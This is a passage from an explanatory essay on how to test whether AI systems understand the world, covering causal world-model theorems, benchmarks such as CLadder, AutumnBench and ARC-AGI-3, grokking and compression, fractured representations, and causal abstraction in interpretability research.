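The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. For example, the agent succeeds if it presses a red button and the lever then opens the door at most k times in 100 pulls, or if it presses a green button and the lever then opens the door more than k times. A capable agent will press red when k is high and green when k is low. If it switches at around k = 50, the lever works about half the time.

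Richens and colleagues also prove that no such model can be recovered from an agent that optimizes only for the next step. To open the door in one step, the agent has to choose the best lever, but it need not know how often the lever works. The model recovered from an agent with longer-term goals is still not a full causal model. It predicts the results of the agent's own actions, but it need not include which of two things that change together, such as the pressure and the needle, causes the other.

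Neither theorem shows that any real system satisfies its conditions. A language model that handles most changes well and a few very badly may not meet the conditions of either. Richens and colleagues tried their method on simulated agents that failed completely at some goals, and it still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. This result is encouraging, but the environment had only 20 states and five actions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the second theorem to agents that see only part of their surroundings, which is closer to a real system's situation.

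The theorems also show less than the word "contain" suggests. Both hold whatever is inside the agent, so they would hold for an enormous look-up table that listed the right action for every goal and situation. Dr Decode, who thinks that understanding lies in how a program works, would have the same objection to that table as to LOOK-UP. Richens and colleagues say that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. To find out whether it does, researchers have to change the system's internal activity, as they did with the taxi network.

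The theorems may be more useful to a tester in their contrapositive form. Under the conditions of the first theorem, if a system has a badly wrong idea of how two things are causally related, there is some change after which it will make bad decisions, and the tester's job is to find that change.

### Causal questions in text

The easiest way to test knowledge of interventions is to ask about them. The best-known set of such questions is CLadder, which Jin and colleagues released in 2023. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes it as 10,000 questions covering all three of Pearl's rungs. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a program makes each question by taking a causal graph (a diagram of which variables affect which) and a query, calculating the answer, and turning the problem into English with a template. A question about the barometer would state that pressure affects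 both the needle and the storm, give the probabilities, and ask whether forcing the needle down makes a storm more likely. The answer is always yes or no, so guessing scores about 50%.

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder tests formal reasoning from given information, since each question supplies the graph and the numbers. A model could do well on it without knowing, for example, what causes storms.

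For *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new questions with the CLadder program. GPT-4 answered 71% correctly, and GPT-5.5, which was allowed to reason before answering, got 94.7% right.

A long-standing objection to such results is that models that answer causal questions correctly are repeating causal facts that people have already written down. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) suspect this in *Causal Parrots*. In their example, a scientist could measure altitude and temperature in many places and infer that higher altitude makes the air colder, while a language model can pick up the same conclusion from an encyclopedia article. Such a model would also repeat falsehoods, which are common in text.

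This is a good reason to distrust correct answers about familiar facts. It matters less for CLadder, because the models did about as well when Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns with nonsense words, and they could not have read the answers to those questions in an encyclopedia. It also should not rule out learning from books altogether, since hardly anyone who knows that smoking causes lung cancer found it out by experiment.

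Clarke and colleagues raise a more specific problem: the CLadder program leaves shortcuts in the questions it writes. Many questions about the average effect of a treatment begin with two probabilities, and comparing them nearly always gives the right answer. In questions about one kind of statistical bias, the answer depends only on whether the wording includes "not". They trained a random forest, a simple statistical method, on features such as the length of the question, certain words and the first two numbers, and it got 87% of the answers right. That 87% is a far better baseline for GPT-5.5's score than the 50% expected from guessing.

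They also removed parts of the questions. Without the background and the description of the causal graph, five leading models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Without numbers needed to calculate the answer, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answer from reliably right to reliably wrong.

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned the shortcuts from copies of CLadder in their training data. That is plausible, but some of their results fit it poorly. A model may be able to guess a missing graph from the story, as a person would. On counterfactual questions in which chance plays no part, the random forest did no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94%, so GPT-5.5 can't have been relying on the forest's features alone. On CounterBench, a similar set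 of counterfactual questions from another team, every commercial model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 scored close to 50%, while the random forest trained on CLadder scored 79%. If the models had been using the forest's shortcuts, they should have done well too. It is odd that models of such different ability got about the same score, and the questions or the instruction to answer in one word may be part of the cause.

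CLadder needs more questions like the one about the barometer. In that question, the probability of a storm is 0.8 when the needle is low and 0.1 when it is high, which wrongly suggests that pushing the needle down brings storms. A model that answered many such questions correctly would have shown that it can tell seeing from doing, at least in written questions.

### Surroundings that the system has to explore

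Questions in text state the causal structure, but in a harder test the system has to discover it by acting. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) propose such a test, WorldTest, in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*. The system first explores an unfamiliar environment with no goal, score or time limit. It then faces a task in a changed version of that environment, and only its behaviour in that task counts. The tester never looks inside the system, so people and programs can take the same test.

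AutumnBench puts the procedure into practice with 43 small worlds made of coloured squares on a grid. Some resemble video games and others simulate things such as growing plants. The player can press arrow keys, click on squares, wait, or reset the world to its starting state. Each world comes with three tasks:

- predict the hidden part of a scene, choosing from six options;
- notice when one of the world's rules has changed;
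- bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

The first of these mainly tests prediction. The third tests interventions most directly, because the player has to know what each action will do. All three depend on how well the player experimented beforehand.

Warrier and colleagues recruited 517 people online and tested five models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People did better than every model on all three tasks. Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th percentile of their scores as the human baseline, to allow for participants who weren't trying. This baseline is demanding, because it probably represents a more reliable performer than most of the participants. Each model had only one attempt at each problem. The people also watched a moving picture, while the models received the grid as lists of colour names. These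 differences may explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it, because the gap appeared in every world.

How the players explored reveals more than their scores. Resets and waiting each made up about an eighth of the different actions that people tried. For every model, the two together made up less than 7%. In 31 of the 43 worlds, Claude never reset. After a reset, people also tended to repeat much of what they had just done, which is how someone would check the effect of changing one thing. Waiting is also useful because it shows what happens when nobody intervenes. The models mostly clicked and pressed keys. In the prediction task, they often stuck to a rule they had inferred earlier, even after noticing that the new evidence contradicted it. Warrier and colleagues note that they have not shown that resetting more would raise a model's score.

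All five models are now more than a year old, so the results describe a useful test better than they describe current AI.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles released in 2026, goes one step further by not telling the player what the goal is. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) says it is meant to test exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out goals in worlds that nobody has seen before. A player has to learn both how each world works and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes. Under the formula in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), if a strong human player finished a level in 10 actions and the system needed 100, the system scores (10/100)², or 1%. A system that finished every level with twice as many actions as the human would score only 25%, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the system failed to work out the puzzles.

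*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports results from a preview held before the full launch in March 2026. The best AI system reached 12.58% efficiency. It was a fairly small network that learned by trial and error, not a large language model. More than 1,200 people played over 3,900 games and completed most of them. Like the AutumnBench scores, these results are early and a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

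ARC-AGI-3 makes recitation very difficult because no text describes the new worlds. But it doesn't separate knowing what an action would do from choosing actions well. A system might learn exactly how a world works and then plan badly. AutumnBench has the same weakness in its third task, though its other two tasks give the tester some idea of whether a system failed to learn how the world works or planned badly.

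Success in a grid world doesn't carry over to medicine. For the panic disorder model, the nearest equivalent would be a randomised trial in which therapists assign patients by coin toss to keep or give up their sedatives. The model would have to predict the difference in train journeys between the two groups before anyone knew the result. A model that had learned only that sedatives and avoidance go together would predict a large difference. If the trial found none, the claim that the model understands this intervention would fail.

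### Whether a system can learn about interventions by reading

Zečević and colleagues accept that a model trained only on recorded text can correctly answer questions about interventions, because text often states causal assumptions outright. They call this a "loop hole" in the argument, based on Pearl's ladder, that a system that has only observed can never learn what interventions do. The theorem about the ladder applies to learners that have observations but no causal assumptions. Zečević and colleagues don't think that reciting causal assumptions from text amounts to understanding.

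The argument also has the simpler flaw of assuming that a learner that doesn't act has no actions in its data. Suppose a repairman tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to push the barometer's needle down, and keeps a log. On the 200 days when he pushed it down, there were 62 storms. Anyone who reads the log can learn, without touching a barometer, that the chance of a storm after forcing the needle down is about 0.31. Medical journals report thousands of randomised trials, which provide the same kind of data.

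The reader has to know why the needle was down. If the repairman pushed it down only when he saw dark clouds, his log would show many more storms, and a reader who didn't know about the clouds would wrongly conclude that pushing the needle down causes storms. Much writing about causes has this defect, so a system that learns from text has to judge which reports come from proper experiments.

A system can also learn a method from text, which contains countless descriptions of people changing one thing, keeping the rest the same and comparing the results. It could then apply the method to an instrument that no text describes, as long as it could act on that instrument. A tester could check this by training a system entirely on records of other people's experiments and then giving it a new device whose causal links appear nowhere in those records. AutumnBench is not quite that test, because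 developers also train leading models by letting them try things and scoring the results. Still, the models' infrequent use of resets suggests that being able to describe a controlled experiment, as any of them surely could, is different from running one unprompted.

Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data leave undetermined, however strong its incentive to do so. If doctors have recorded only which patients with a new disease took a drug and which recovered, then without further assumptions, no training method will let a language model work out from those records whether the drug works, and the doctors can't work it out from them either.

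## Understanding as unification under few principles

A system might correctly predict the result of every experiment in a physics textbook, including those where somebody intervenes, and still store each result as a separate fact. A good physicist derives the same results from a few laws. If understanding is unification, a system understands a subject better the more cases it covers and the fewer principles it needs.

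Two philosophers of science, Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher, are the usual sources for this idea. Friedman proposed in 1974 that we understand more when fewer independent assumptions account for more facts. Kitcher, writing in 1981 and 1989, counted patterns of argument rather than assumptions. As Freeborn describes his view, science advances understanding by reusing the same patterns of reasoning to derive descriptions of many phenomena. For example, a physicist can calculate a cannonball's path by working out the force on it and dividing by its mass to get the acceleration. She can use the same steps to calculate the path of a planet.

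Counting assumptions is hard because anyone can join a hundred unrelated facts with "and" and call the result one assumption. In 2015, the philosopher Ioannis Votsis proposed judging whether a theory is unified by whether evidence for one part also supports the other parts. If Newton's laws correctly predict the Moon's motion, we have more reason to trust them about cannonballs. Votsis uses the term "monstrous" for a combination whose parts lack this connection, such as the claim that Mars moves in an ellipse and Indian elephants have small ears, since observing Mars tells us nothing about the ears.

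### From Brahe to Gauss

Freeborn uses the history of planetary orbits to illustrate how understanding deepens. Tycho Brahe had accurate records of where Mars had been and could predict where it would be next by filling in the gaps, but he had no principle that explained the positions. Kepler derived the positions from an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, though he had to accept the ellipse as a brute fact. Newton derived the ellipse from his law of gravitation but could not fully explain why the force weakens with the square of the distance.

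Carl Friedrich Gauss's work suggests why an influence that spreads evenly in all directions from a point weakens with the square of the distance. At distance r it covers a sphere with an area of 4πr², so doubling the distance spreads it over four times the area and leaves it a quarter as strong. In Freeborn's view, each of these men understood more than the one before, because he could derive what his predecessor had to assume.

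The sequence combines two kinds of progress. Newton's laws explain Kepler's ellipses and also the paths of cannonballs, which Kepler's laws do not cover. Gauss's argument adds nothing to Newton's predictions about planets, but the same geometry explains why a lamp looks a quarter as bright from twice as far away. A tester who only compared predictions of Mars's position could not tell Gauss's understanding from Newton's.

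### Measuring unification in bits

In 2019, the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld gave an account of understanding as compression. Queloz and Beckmann group it with Friedman's and Kitcher's views. The views are connected because compressing many cases into one rule also unifies them. An advantage of compression is that bits are easier to count than principles.

Freeborn uses a standard formula from information theory. Let D be the data and H a hypothesis about them. The description length, which is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis together with whatever it leaves unexplained, is

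L(D, H) = L(H) + L(D | H)

The hypothesis compresses the data only if this total is smaller than the cost of listing the data outright:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Addition modulo 113 is clock-style addition with the numbers 0 to 112, and it has 12,769 ordered pairs of inputs. Each answer is one of 113 numbers, so specifying it takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits. A full table of answers therefore takes about 87,000 bits.

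In the programming language Python, a command that generates the whole table is

[(a+b)%113 for a in range(113) for b in range(113)]

It has 51 characters, which at eight bits each makes 408 bits. It gets every answer right, so L(D | H) is zero and the total is less than a two-hundredth of the table's length. (Strictly, someone who doesn't have Python would also need a description of the language, but that cost doesn't grow with the table.)

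There are degrees of compression between the table and the rule. A pupil who notices only that a + b equals b + a can discard nearly half the table, leaving about 44,000 bits. A rule with exceptions also falls in between. Suppose the command gave the wrong answer for 100 of the sums. Each correction would take about 14 bits to identify the sum and 7 to give the right answer, raising the total to roughly 2,500 bits. With exceptions listed this way, a rule that was wrong about a third of the time would save nothing over the table.

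The difference in length between a rule and a table grows with the number of cases. For addition modulo 1,009, the table would take about 10 million bits, while the command would be only three characters longer. Freeborn suggests that a sign of memorisation is that a system's effective description length grows in step with the number of examples, which it does not do if the system has a rule.

The number of weights in a network is a poor measure of its description length. The network Freeborn trained on addition modulo 113 has roughly 400,000 weights, going by the dimensions he reports. At 32 bits each, they take up about 13 million bits, around 150 times as much as the table. The number of weights also stays the same throughout training, whether the network is memorising sums or computing them.

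Description length is the length of the shortest description that would reproduce the network's answers. The stored weights are usually much longer than this, because many can be rounded off or set to zero without changing any answer, and others duplicate one another. Nobody has a general method for finding the shortest description, so researchers estimate its length.

### How a small network learned to add

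In 2022, Power and colleagues described grokking, a neural network's late switch from memorising sums in clock arithmetic to computing them. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues analysed the inner workings of a network that had made this switch. Beckmann and Queloz explain that team's findings in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025).

The network was a small transformer, and its accuracy on unseen sums shot up after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

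By then it was adding numbers as angles, with 113 steps making a full circle. To add 55 and 71, it in effect rotates by 55 steps and then by 71 more. The total of 126 steps is one full turn plus 13, so it lands on the right answer without a separate step for the remainder. A network can do this with ordinary arithmetic, because school trigonometry has a formula for it:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

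A similar formula gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by how close it is to the landing point, using the cosine of the angle between them.

One circle isn't precise enough, because the cosine is almost flat near its peak. The correct answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998. The network therefore uses several circles that turn at different speeds. Suppose a second circle turns 20 times as fast. On that circle 12 and 14 score only 0.44, although some distant numbers, such as 30, score 0.998. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 13 a total of 2 and every other number at most 1.87. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds, which separates the right answer from the rest more clearly.

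The researchers tracked the change from memorising to computing by switching off parts of the network at different stages of training. They switched off the adding circuit to measure how well the network did from memory, and everything else to measure how well the circuit did alone. The network first memorised the examples, then built the circuit while the memorised answers were still in place, and finally lost those answers. Its score on unseen sums jumped only in the last stage. Anyone watching only the scores would have thought that the network learned the rule suddenly, and later than it did.

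Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, removed the memorised answers. The researchers saw grokking consistently only when they used this penalty. According to Beckmann and Queloz, estimates of a network's description length typically fall as it groks, which the compression account predicts.

This is about as clear a case of unification as anyone has found in a network, but the one procedure covers only 12,769 sums. As Freeborn points out, there is no evidence that such a network has any grasp of arithmetic beyond them.

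### One adder for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Language models learn arithmetic as part of their general training, which is not designed to make them discover the rule for addition. Nikankin and colleagues (2025) looked inside several such models and, Freeborn reports, found a collection of heuristics rather than memorised answers or the general rule. In Meta's Llama-3, each heuristic applied only to a limited range of numbers. For example, one might favour answers between 150 and 180 when both numbers being added are in the eighties.

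Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a more unified method in a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. They asked it questions such as "what month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. To answer the August question, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as it would for any two numbers, and later converts 14 into February. Earlier work had shown that language models represent the months in a circle, which suggested that the model would instead answer by moving round a circle of twelve.

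The researchers tested this by copying the internal activity that represents the sum from one question into another. When they copied it from "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers questions about months. Copying from a question about months into an ordinary sum produced the expected number in more than 60% of cases, counting answers that were too large by exactly 100 as correct. The model also represented sums of 9 and 21 differently at this stage, although it later converts both to September.

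Much of the adding takes place in 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer cut it only to 86%. Nearly all the neurons that mattered for months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28.

Like the small network, these neurons use several circles, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The circle with a period of 5 puts 4, 9, 14 and 19 at the same point, but the circle with a period of 20 separates them. Two of the neurons track only whether the sum is odd or even. When the researchers switched off only those two, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring number.

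Feucht and colleagues' result may conflict less with the heuristics than it first appears to. A neuron that registers only whether a sum is odd is a very crude heuristic, but all 28 neurons together add fairly well.

Although the model used a shared adder, it was not good at everything that involves adding. It answered 97% of hour questions correctly but only 82% of month questions, even when the question covered no more than a year, and most of its mistakes came when the answer ran past December. On longer periods, such as "twenty months after October", it often reached the correct sum, 30, but failed to convert it to June. It also did badly when asked directly for sums modulo 7, 12 or 24. The evidence therefore supports the claim that this model adds months, weekdays and hours by one method, but not that it has a single method for handling cycles. The researchers did not test subtraction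 or other models, or work out how the model converts 14 into February.

### The fractured understanding hypothesis

Freeborn thinks that networks often have real understanding, but that it is usually fractured, made up of many pieces that each work locally rather than a few principles that work everywhere.

His examples are meant to show both parts of this claim. He trained a small network to reproduce a doughnut-shaped surface by giving it a number for each of 262,144 points in the surrounding space. The surface it learned had exactly one hole, although its training included no explicit information about holes. The network got the overall shape right but built the surface from flat patches. Similarly, his curve-fitting network for Mars had no orbit connecting one position to another.

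Another of his examples is a network that other researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of her own. The network still learned to keep track of the board, and changing its internal record of a disc changed which moves it predicted, in line with the rules. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a later analysis of how the network updates that record. The network seems to use many local rules, such as one that applies only when somebody has just played on A4 and there are already discs on B4 and C4, whereas a person learns one rule for capturing discs that works anywhere on the board.

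Freeborn expects such patchworks to be common because a large network can fit its data in many ways and training improves it in small steps, so it will often find a set of local fixes before it finds a general rule. Once the fixes work well enough, nothing pushes the network to reorganise unless the training includes something like weight decay.

This is plausible, and it would help explain why a model can do well on a hard problem and then fail on an easier one. But as a claim about networks in general, it is hard to refute, because Freeborn accepts that some networks do find unifying rules and doesn't say how many would have to do so to prove him wrong. He also accepts that much human understanding is just as piecemeal. Someone who catches balls well on Earth would probably miss them on the Moon.

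Kumar and colleagues make a related argument by comparing two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The second had the same layout of neurons, but the researchers trained it to copy the first one's picture in the usual way, by reducing errors step by step. Each network takes the position of a point and returns its colour, so the picture shows all of the network's output.

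The two skulls look identical, but the networks produce them differently. In the first network, the left and right sides come from the same internal pattern, and changing a single weight can open the mouth or make an eye wink. In the second, the symmetry appears only at the end, and changing a weight distorts the picture in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the second network's representation fractured, because it handles one idea in several disconnected places, and entangled, because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent.

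Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning made the difference. The ancestors of the first skull were symmetrical long before they looked like skulls, and later versions inherited the symmetry. The second network was trained directly to reproduce the finished picture. This explanation is attractive, but each network learned only one picture, and learning that faces are symmetrical is far more useful to a language model trained on millions of them. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that more data might lead a network to discover such regularities.

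Their evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different procedures for stationery and animals. That could be true, but GPT-3 might instead have had one adder and failed at some other step, as Llama did when it reached 30 but failed to get from there to June. GPT-4 did not make GPT-3's mistake, but as Kumar and colleagues say, its correct answers don't show whether it has one procedure or just more patches.

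### Why many parts need not be a defect

Queloz and Beckmann object to the word "fractured" because it suggests that something has broken. In their view, a model can understand a task through many mechanisms that work together, and having several can make it more accurate and harder to disrupt. For example, Claude used two pathways to add 36 and 59. An observer who noticed only the one that made a rough estimate might have wrongly concluded that Claude was guessing.

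Unification depends on how widely a system reuses its parts, rather than on how many parts it has. Llama's adder has 28 neurons and the small network needs several circles, but in both cases the same parts serve a wide range of questions. The Othello network is a less convincing example of unification if each of its local rules really does apply to only a few positions. Such a network can cover the whole board even if none of the rules it uses in one corner help it in another.

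Some subjects also leave little to unify. English has a rule for most plurals, but learners have to memorise "children" and "mice". A system that stored these as exceptions would understand English plurals better than one that applied the rule to everything. The description-length formula allows for this, since L(D | H) includes the bits needed to encode the exceptions.

### Testing whether a correction carries over

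Kumar and colleagues point out a practical problem with fracture. If a model does arithmetic one way for calculus and another for physics, teaching it a better method in calculus won't help it with physics. This suggests a test that doesn't require looking inside the system. A tester teaches or corrects the system on one kind of case and checks whether it improves on other cases that fall under the same principle.

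Many people with panic disorder avoid places that would be hard to leave during an attack, such as trains, lifts and the middle of a cinema row. To test whether the model that predicts what these patients will avoid links such places by this principle, its developers could correct its mistakes about trains alone and then test it on lifts and cinemas. They should also test it on something that patients avoid for a different reason, such as coffee, which can make the heart race. If the model improves on lifts and cinemas but not on coffee, it probably links the three places as the principle does. If it also improves on coffee, the extra training may just have made it better at reading patients' records.

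The test should include cases where the correction should not carry over. A patient who avoids trains because she was once in a rail accident may be comfortable in a lift. If the model predicts after the correction that she will avoid lifts, it has applied the principle too broadly.

The tester has to specify exactly which principle she is testing. In Llama, improving addition should help with months, weekdays and hours, because the model uses the same neurons for all three, but improving the step that turns 14 into February might not help with weekdays. If she described the principle only as "calculating with cycles", she could count either outcome as a success or a failure after the fact.

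Retraining can also alter what it is supposed to reveal, as the dispute over the network trained on orbits showed. One alternative is to explain the correction in the conversation, without changing the weights. Another is to damage the system and see how far the damage spreads, as Feucht and colleagues did when they switched off the 28 neurons.

### Shortcuts also compress

A short rule can fit the data for the wrong reason. Freeborn notes that a network which recognises animals by the background of the photograph has compressed its training data, because the background helps predict the label.

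The shortcut can even give the shorter description. Suppose a network has to label 1,000 photographs, half of which show cats. Listing the labels takes 1,000 bits. Most of the cats are on sofas, so the rule "if there is a sofa, there is a cat" gets 950 right. Say that this rule takes 200 bits to state and that a rule which actually recognises cats takes 600. (Real rules would be much longer.) An efficient list of the 50 exceptions takes about 290 bits, so the sofa rule and its exceptions take about 490 bits, 110 fewer than the cat rule.

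More data would help as long as it kept including exceptions to the sofa rule. With 10,000 photographs and the same rate of error, the sofa rule would take about 3,100 bits and the cat rule still only 600. But if every cat in the collection were on a sofa and no other animal were, the sofa rule would be shorter however many photographs there were.

Freeborn therefore treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, and keeps his condition that irrelevant changes must not affect the answers. The mistake is to measure description length over the wrong data. A claim that a network understands what cats look like covers cats in gardens, in snow and on kitchen tables. The sofa rule needs a long list of exceptions to handle all those cases, so it loses its advantage.

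Since nobody can list every such case, the tester has to guess which shortcuts the network might be using and look for cases where those shortcuts give the wrong answer. The carry-over test needs the same precaution. If she corrects the network on one cat on a sofa and it then does better on other cats on sofas, either rule could explain the improvement. She would learn more by correcting it on a cat in the snow and then showing it a cat on a kitchen table and a dog in the snow.

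## Understanding as translation between levels of description

An engineer can describe the same chip in terms of voltages, logic gates or arithmetic. Each of these vocabularies is a level of description. In this sense, a system understands the chip if it can take a fact or a change at one level and say what it amounts to at another, and if it reaches the same answer by reasoning at either level. For example, if the system is told that a particular wire has come loose, it should be able to say which sums the chip will now get wrong.

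A system could perform well at each level and still fail this test. It might describe how transistors work and do sums perfectly, but be unable to identify which sum a given pattern of voltages represents.

### Gases, calculators and burning hydrogen

The philosopher Ernest Nagel asked what it takes to derive one scientific theory from another, such as the laws of gases from the mechanics of molecules. Temperature is not a term in mechanics, so the derivation needs what philosophers call a bridge law, a statement that connects the two vocabularies. The bridge law here is that a gas's temperature is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules.

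According to the gas law, heating a sealed tank of gas from 300 to 600 kelvin doubles its pressure. The molecular account gives the same answer. Doubling the absolute temperature doubles the molecules' average kinetic energy, which makes them √2 times as fast. They then hit the walls √2 times as often and √2 times as hard, so the pressure doubles.

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, applied a similar idea to information processing in 1982. He distinguished between what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A pocket calculator and a child with a pencil can both add 36 and 59, using different procedures and very different parts. There can be more than three levels. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives the example of stochastic gradient descent, a general method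 for training networks. A version called Adam specifies some of the details the general method leaves open, and each program that runs Adam specifies still more.

Chemistry teachers want pupils to connect what they can see with what the molecules are doing and with the symbols on the page. When hydrogen burns, a pupil sees a flame and drops of water, and the equation is 2H₂ + O₂ → 2H₂O. She can learn to balance such equations by adjusting the numbers until both sides match, without realising that 2H₂O stands for two separate molecules. Changing the example shows whether she has made the connection. If four hydrogen molecules meet only one oxygen molecule, they produce two water molecules and leave two hydrogen molecules over, so she should expect the leftover gas to burn when someone lets in more air.

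Freeborn doubts that neural networks usually have this kind of understanding, because what they learn often does not match the natural variables of the target and is "not explicitly reductive". For example, a network might predict gas pressures well without containing anything that corresponds to temperature, or any statement of how temperature depends on molecules.

### A one-bit adder at two levels

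Bieger and Thórisson's running example, a full adder, is simple enough to show exactly when a translation is correct. They point out that someone can understand its gates as electronics or as logic, with chemistry and physics below and the circuit's use in some larger device above. The next level up from logic is arithmetic.

Leaving out the delays, the adder takes three inputs, a, b and c, each 0 or 1. Its gates compute

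q = a AND b

r = a XOR b

sum = r XOR c

carry = (r AND c) OR q

XOR gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1. The carry and the sum together form a binary number, 2 × carry + sum. The arithmetical account is shorter: add a and b to get M, then output M + c. The translation between the two accounts is

M = 2q + r

If a and b are both 1, then q is 1 and r is 0, so M is 2, as it should be.

Agreement on ordinary inputs is not enough, because a completely different circuit could also add correctly. The two accounts should also agree about what happens when somebody interferes with the circuit halfway through. Causal abstraction is the theory of when they do. In the version that Geiger and colleagues use, L is the detailed model, H is the coarser one, i is an intervention on L, and Run gives the values that all the variables end up with. The condition is

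τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here τ translates values and ω translates interventions. The left side is the result of intervening in the circuit, running it and translating the outcome into arithmetic. The right side is the result of translating the intervention first and then doing the arithmetic. The two sides must match for every intervention that ω translates.

Suppose that she holds c at 1 and forces q and r to each possible pair of values:

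| Forced q, r | Carry, sum | Circuit's answer | M = 2q + r | M + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The accounts agree in the first three rows. In the last row the circuit gives 2 and the arithmetic gives 4. The adder never reaches that state by itself, because q is 1 only when both a and b are 1, and then r is 0. The translation therefore holds only for states the adder can normally reach.

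A good way to test whether a system understands the adder is therefore to ask what q = r = 1 means in arithmetic. The right answer is that it has no arithmetic meaning, since no two binary digits add up to 3. A system that applies the formula mechanically will answer "M is 3". The tester also has to choose her cases carefully, because when c is 0, the circuit and the arithmetic both give 3 in the forbidden state, and she would not notice that the translation had failed.

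Researchers who study neural networks usually avoid impossible states by copying internal activity from one run into another. Feucht and colleagues did this when they copied the sum of 6 and 8 into a question about months. Geiger and colleagues call this an interchange intervention. In the adder, it means copying q and r together from a run where a and b are both 1 into a run where a and b are both 0.

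A high-level variable need not correspond to a single part. Geiger and colleagues describe a small network that takes four binary digits and, among other things, computes whether the first two are the same. The network represents sameness through equal activity in two units, rather than through a dedicated unit. A later layer of four units corresponds to nothing in the high-level account.

An abstraction that matches a model on every tested input may also fail on the next one. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online discussion, includes a short proof that for any model and a correct abstraction of it over inputs 1 to n, there is another model that behaves identically on those inputs but doesn't fit the abstraction at n + 1. A claim about translation therefore needs to state its scope, as does a claim about prediction.

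### When the translator does the work

Suppose a program adds three binary digits, a, b and c, by looking up the answer in a table with eight rows, one for each combination of digits. Its only internal state is the row it has selected. A researcher proposes that the program also computes M = a + b and then adds c. She finds M by adding the first two digits of the row's label. Whichever row she switches the program to, M and the output match the arithmetic. For example, switching from row 0,0,1 to row 1,1,1 changes M from 0 to 2 and the output from 1 to 3.

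But the program never adds a and b; the researcher does that in her translation. She could match the same table equally well to a procedure that adds b and c first. In the circuit of gates, by contrast, q and r carry no information about c, so nobody could find b + c there.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be matched to any algorithm if the translation may be arbitrarily complex. They also experimented on an untrained language model with random weights. With a sufficiently flexible translation, they could interpret it as running an algorithm that identifies who received something in a sentence.

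Philosophers faced this problem long ago. Geiger and colleagues recount an early proposal that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping takes its states to the states of the computation. Critics argued that such mappings are far too easy to find. Requiring the system and the computation to agree under interventions was supposed to help, but the theorem shows that it doesn't help enough.

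Most researchers restrict the translation to linear functions, which are weighted sums like 2q + r. They do this because many features in networks seem to be directions in the internal activity, and a weighted sum can read off a direction. The definition of causal abstraction does not require linearity, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow without it. Researchers will miss variables that the network uses if the limit on complexity is too tight, and will find variables that aren't there if it is too loose.

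Requiring translations to be linear doesn't fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear translations link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. More flexible translations make this more likely. With one of them, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Such a spurious match doesn't prove that the real variable is missing, since the network may represent it in a form the translation can't capture.

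Others have proposed further restrictions on which translations to allow. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) uses linear maps in both directions and limits their size, so they cannot amplify a faint trace into a strong signal. *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes taking the high-level variables from established theories of language instead of searching through arbitrary ones. Geiger and colleagues think such questions are best pursued in connection with generalisation and prediction.

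A tester could combine these proposals by fixing the high-level variables and the form of the translation in advance, fitting the translation on some inputs and testing it on others. She could also use a random, untrained network as a control, because finding the algorithm in the trained network shows nothing if the same method finds it equally well in the untrained one.

### From words to code and back

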